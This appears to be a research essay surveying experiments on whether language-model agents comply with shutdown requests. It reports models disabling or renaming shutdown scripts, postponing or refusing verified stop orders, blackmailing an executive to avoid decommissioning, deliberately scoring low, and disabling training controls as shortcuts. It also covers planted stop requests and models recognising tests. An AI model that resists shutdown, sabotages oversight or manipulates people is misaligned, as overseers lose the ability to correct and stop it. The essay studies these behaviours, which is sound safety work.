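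The need for approval could be the larger drawback in everyday use, since a coding agent that takes 500 actions would need 500 approvals. The evidence for POST is better, but none of it comes from agents doing long tasks with real tools. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to insert shutdown requests into such tasks, but they have so far applied it only to seven existing general-purpose models.

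The two approaches could also work together. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, for agents that turn out neither to share people's goals nor to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Even a weak and patchy aversion would add to what the agent loses by resisting, and a neutral agent won't accept such losses for any amount of extra time.

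## How models respond when told to stop

The language models in general use come from ordinary training, not from either of these designs. When researchers test how such models react to a shutdown that interrupts their work, some resist, occasionally by sabotage. How often they resist depends heavily on the wording of the instructions.

### Sabotage during a maths test

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, each of which the model fetched by running a command. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

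These models had a task and no reason to think they should let the shutdown interrupt it. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that they should allow it even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4's resistance at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

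*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that most models in the same experiment resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and normally outranks the user's message. It is hard to see why putting the instruction there would make finishing the task more valuable or make it less clear which instruction has priority.

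### Confusion or self-preservation?

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the test with a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 7% of the time with no advance instruction and 84% when instructed beforehand in the prompt to allow shutdown. In the remaining runs, it explored the files and sometimes tried to disable or rename the shutdown script. It wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also considered whether the notice was part of the challenge.

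The researchers then made clear that shutdown had priority and that the models should comply by continuing to run the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. The results were the same when the researchers added to the prompt that a newer model would replace the current one, which would be wiped. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

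These results are good evidence that the three models weren't protecting their own existence for its own sake. They don't show that confusion caused the resistance, because a model with the goal of finishing its task could behave the same way. An order that ranks shutdown first removes any doubt about which instruction takes priority, but it also gives such a model a stronger reason to stop. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task removes both the doubt and the reason to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had kept resisting after fairly clear instructions.

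Some readers made a similar objection in the post's comments. One argued that the models had recognised that shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, and gave more weight to explicit orders. On this view, clearer instructions suppress one unwanted behaviour without changing the reasoning that produced it. A defender of the post replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries between tasks, because people can also add constraints in the prompt. The critic answered that a model could work out anew in each task that shutdown would get in its way.

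Another commenter thought the original instruction was clear enough, since a person told to hand over their pen during a quiz wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it anyway.

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, found confusion in another apparent case of self-preservation. They gave models an arithmetic test and told them in a document that any model scoring above 50% would lose some of its knowledge instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%, although R1 could get nearly everything right. R1's reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. After the researchers reworded the prompt and document, R1's rate fell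 to 4.2% and o3's to 0%. But they also moved the threat to a note at the bottom of the document, so the models may have taken it less seriously.

The results of an Anthropic experiment that Perez recounts are harder to explain by confusion about a task. Researchers placed models in a simulated company where an executive planned to decommission them, and five leading models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement model had the same aims, which fits a preference for continuing to run better than a preference for finishing a task. However, the scenario supplied both the threat and the compromising secret, and Kroiz and colleagues warn that such cues can suggest the behaviour to a model. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resisting shutdown was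 among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%.

### Interrupting recorded work

Biyani and colleagues' method, ShutdownMod, cuts off a recording of an agent partway through an ordinary task, adds a request to stop and prompts a model for the next step. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the trusted operator sent it.

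The researchers tested seven models with six wordings of the request to stop, at ten points in each recording. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' sessions with coding agents). This gave 63,000 tests in total. Models postponed, refused or carried on working most often in the Terminal-Bench 2 recordings, at 3.6% of tests. The rate was 1.4% for SWE-chat and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified.

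The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2. In the last column, the request to stop was hidden in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Non-compliant, with verification | Stopped, with verification | Stopped, without verification | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
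| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues report that Qwen's non-compliance rises from 11.7% to 47.5% without verification. This exaggerates the difference, because a reply that neither stopped nor did any work counted as non-compliance in the tests without verification but as no decision in the main tests. The share of replies that stopped is a fairer comparison. By that measure, verification still helped six of the seven models, but DeepSeek did much worse with it, perhaps because the longer list of options gave it more ways to reply in the wrong format.

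Biyani and colleagues also conclude that agents without verification face a tradeoff, since the models that most reliably obey genuine stop requests are also the easiest to stop with a planted one. But every planted request used the same wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer. When that wording arrived through the normal channel, DeepSeek and Kimi always stopped and Fable 5 stopped 96% of the time. These three models rarely stopped for the planted version, so they could largely tell the two apart without a signature. Other agents can't tell genuine requests from fake ones. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had copied the owner's display name.

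### The reasons agents gave

A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies from the main tests by the reason they gave. The table leaves out some smaller categories.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
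| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| No reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels don't establish why the agents kept going. A model's stated reason can have played no part in its choice, and half of the SWE-bench replies included no reason. The replies that agreed to stop but selected "postpone" look more like mistakes with the controls than resistance. On SWE-chat, a plain "stop now" produced more non-compliance than any other wording, and these replies make up 46% of the non-compliant replies to it.

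The timing of the requests gives some evidence that doesn't rely on stated reasons. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 22% in the first tenth of the recordings to 3% in the last, and its complaints about suspicious requests became rarer too. Suspicion explains this better than a tendency to finish nearly complete work, which can't be the main reason for Qwen's non-compliance. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, as one would expect if it became more reluctant to stop near the end.

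On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the agent had verified the signature, so doubt about the sender can't easily explain them. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi confirmed the request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

The wording of the request also affected how much agents resisted. In the main tests, they resisted least when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. This fits a preference for finishing, since the work no longer had any value. But without verification, agents resisted the overseer's emergency halt even less, although the halt didn't reduce the work's value.

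In the tests without verification, agents often didn't stop when they were warned that they had used 95% of their token budget and then ordered to terminate immediately. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 didn't stop for 70% of these warnings, compared with 4% of the overseer's halts. Some agents treated the warning as a deadline. Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

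Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Before the shutdown request appeared, the SWE-chat average was only 0.43. The same judges gave transcripts from real use an average of 0.81, so a score of 0.79 isn't alarming. But the scores don't show whether the tested models themselves believed they were being tested.

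### How well the theorems fit

Thornley's theorems concern an agent that tries to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. ShutdownMod tests only whether an agent obeys when asked to shut down, so an agent that tricked its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The maths test comes closer to the situation in the theorems, because the models could tamper with the shutdown script.

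The theorems also assume stable preferences between outcomes. Fable 5 responded very differently to an overseer's halt and a budget warning, though both lead to much the same outcome, in which the agent stops and leaves its work unfinished. This fits Thorstad's account, in which an agent would rather continue but still prefers to comply when someone with authority clearly asks it to stop. One could keep the theorems' assumption by saying that the agent infers different consequences from each wording, or by counting the wording as part of the outcome, but these explanations are less natural.

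The experiments also disagree on whether more capable models resist more. The three most capable models resisted most in the maths test, but the small Qwen model resisted most in the main ShutdownMod tests. Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models a plain request to stop, without verification. The even smaller Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78% of cases, while seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, always stopped. Developers may have trained the stronger models more thoroughly to follow instructions.

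### An experiment that could separate the explanations

*Model Incrimination* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't show that a model is misaligned, because confusion can lead to the same action. To find the cause, researchers have to change one possible factor at a time. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with seven office-style tasks, each offering a shortcut such as disabling the controls that were about to end a training run.

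Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. When the rules forbade the shortcut, blocking the official way to finish the task raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. When the rules allowed it, making the shortcut useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no effect, nor did adding that its own existence was at stake. This suggests that agents took shortcuts mainly to finish the task. But only some of the tasks involved a shutdown, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases.

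A similar design could test shutdown directly. The researchers would give every agent a verified request and a clear statement that stopping has priority, then ask it to restate the priority to confirm that it understood. After that, they would vary only what happens to the work. The explanations make different predictions:

| What happens to the work | Only confused before | Wants to finish the task | Wants to keep running |
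|---|---|---|---|
| It is lost | Stops | Resists | Resists |
| Another agent finishes it | Stops | Stops | Resists |
| The agent has already submitted it | Stops | Stops | Resists |

An agent that prefers to finish might still stop in the first case if it gives more weight to obedience. The researchers should therefore also raise the value of the unfinished work and see whether the agent resists more. To test Thornley's theorems, they would have to let the agent give up something it values to make the request less likely.

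All these experiments use goals from the prompt or the scenario, whereas the worry about advanced agents mostly concerns goals they acquire in training. Biyani and colleagues suggest running ShutdownMod on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. In the comments on the DeepMind post, a co-author expected shutdown resistance to be stronger if fine-tuning had given a model the goal that conflicts with stopping.
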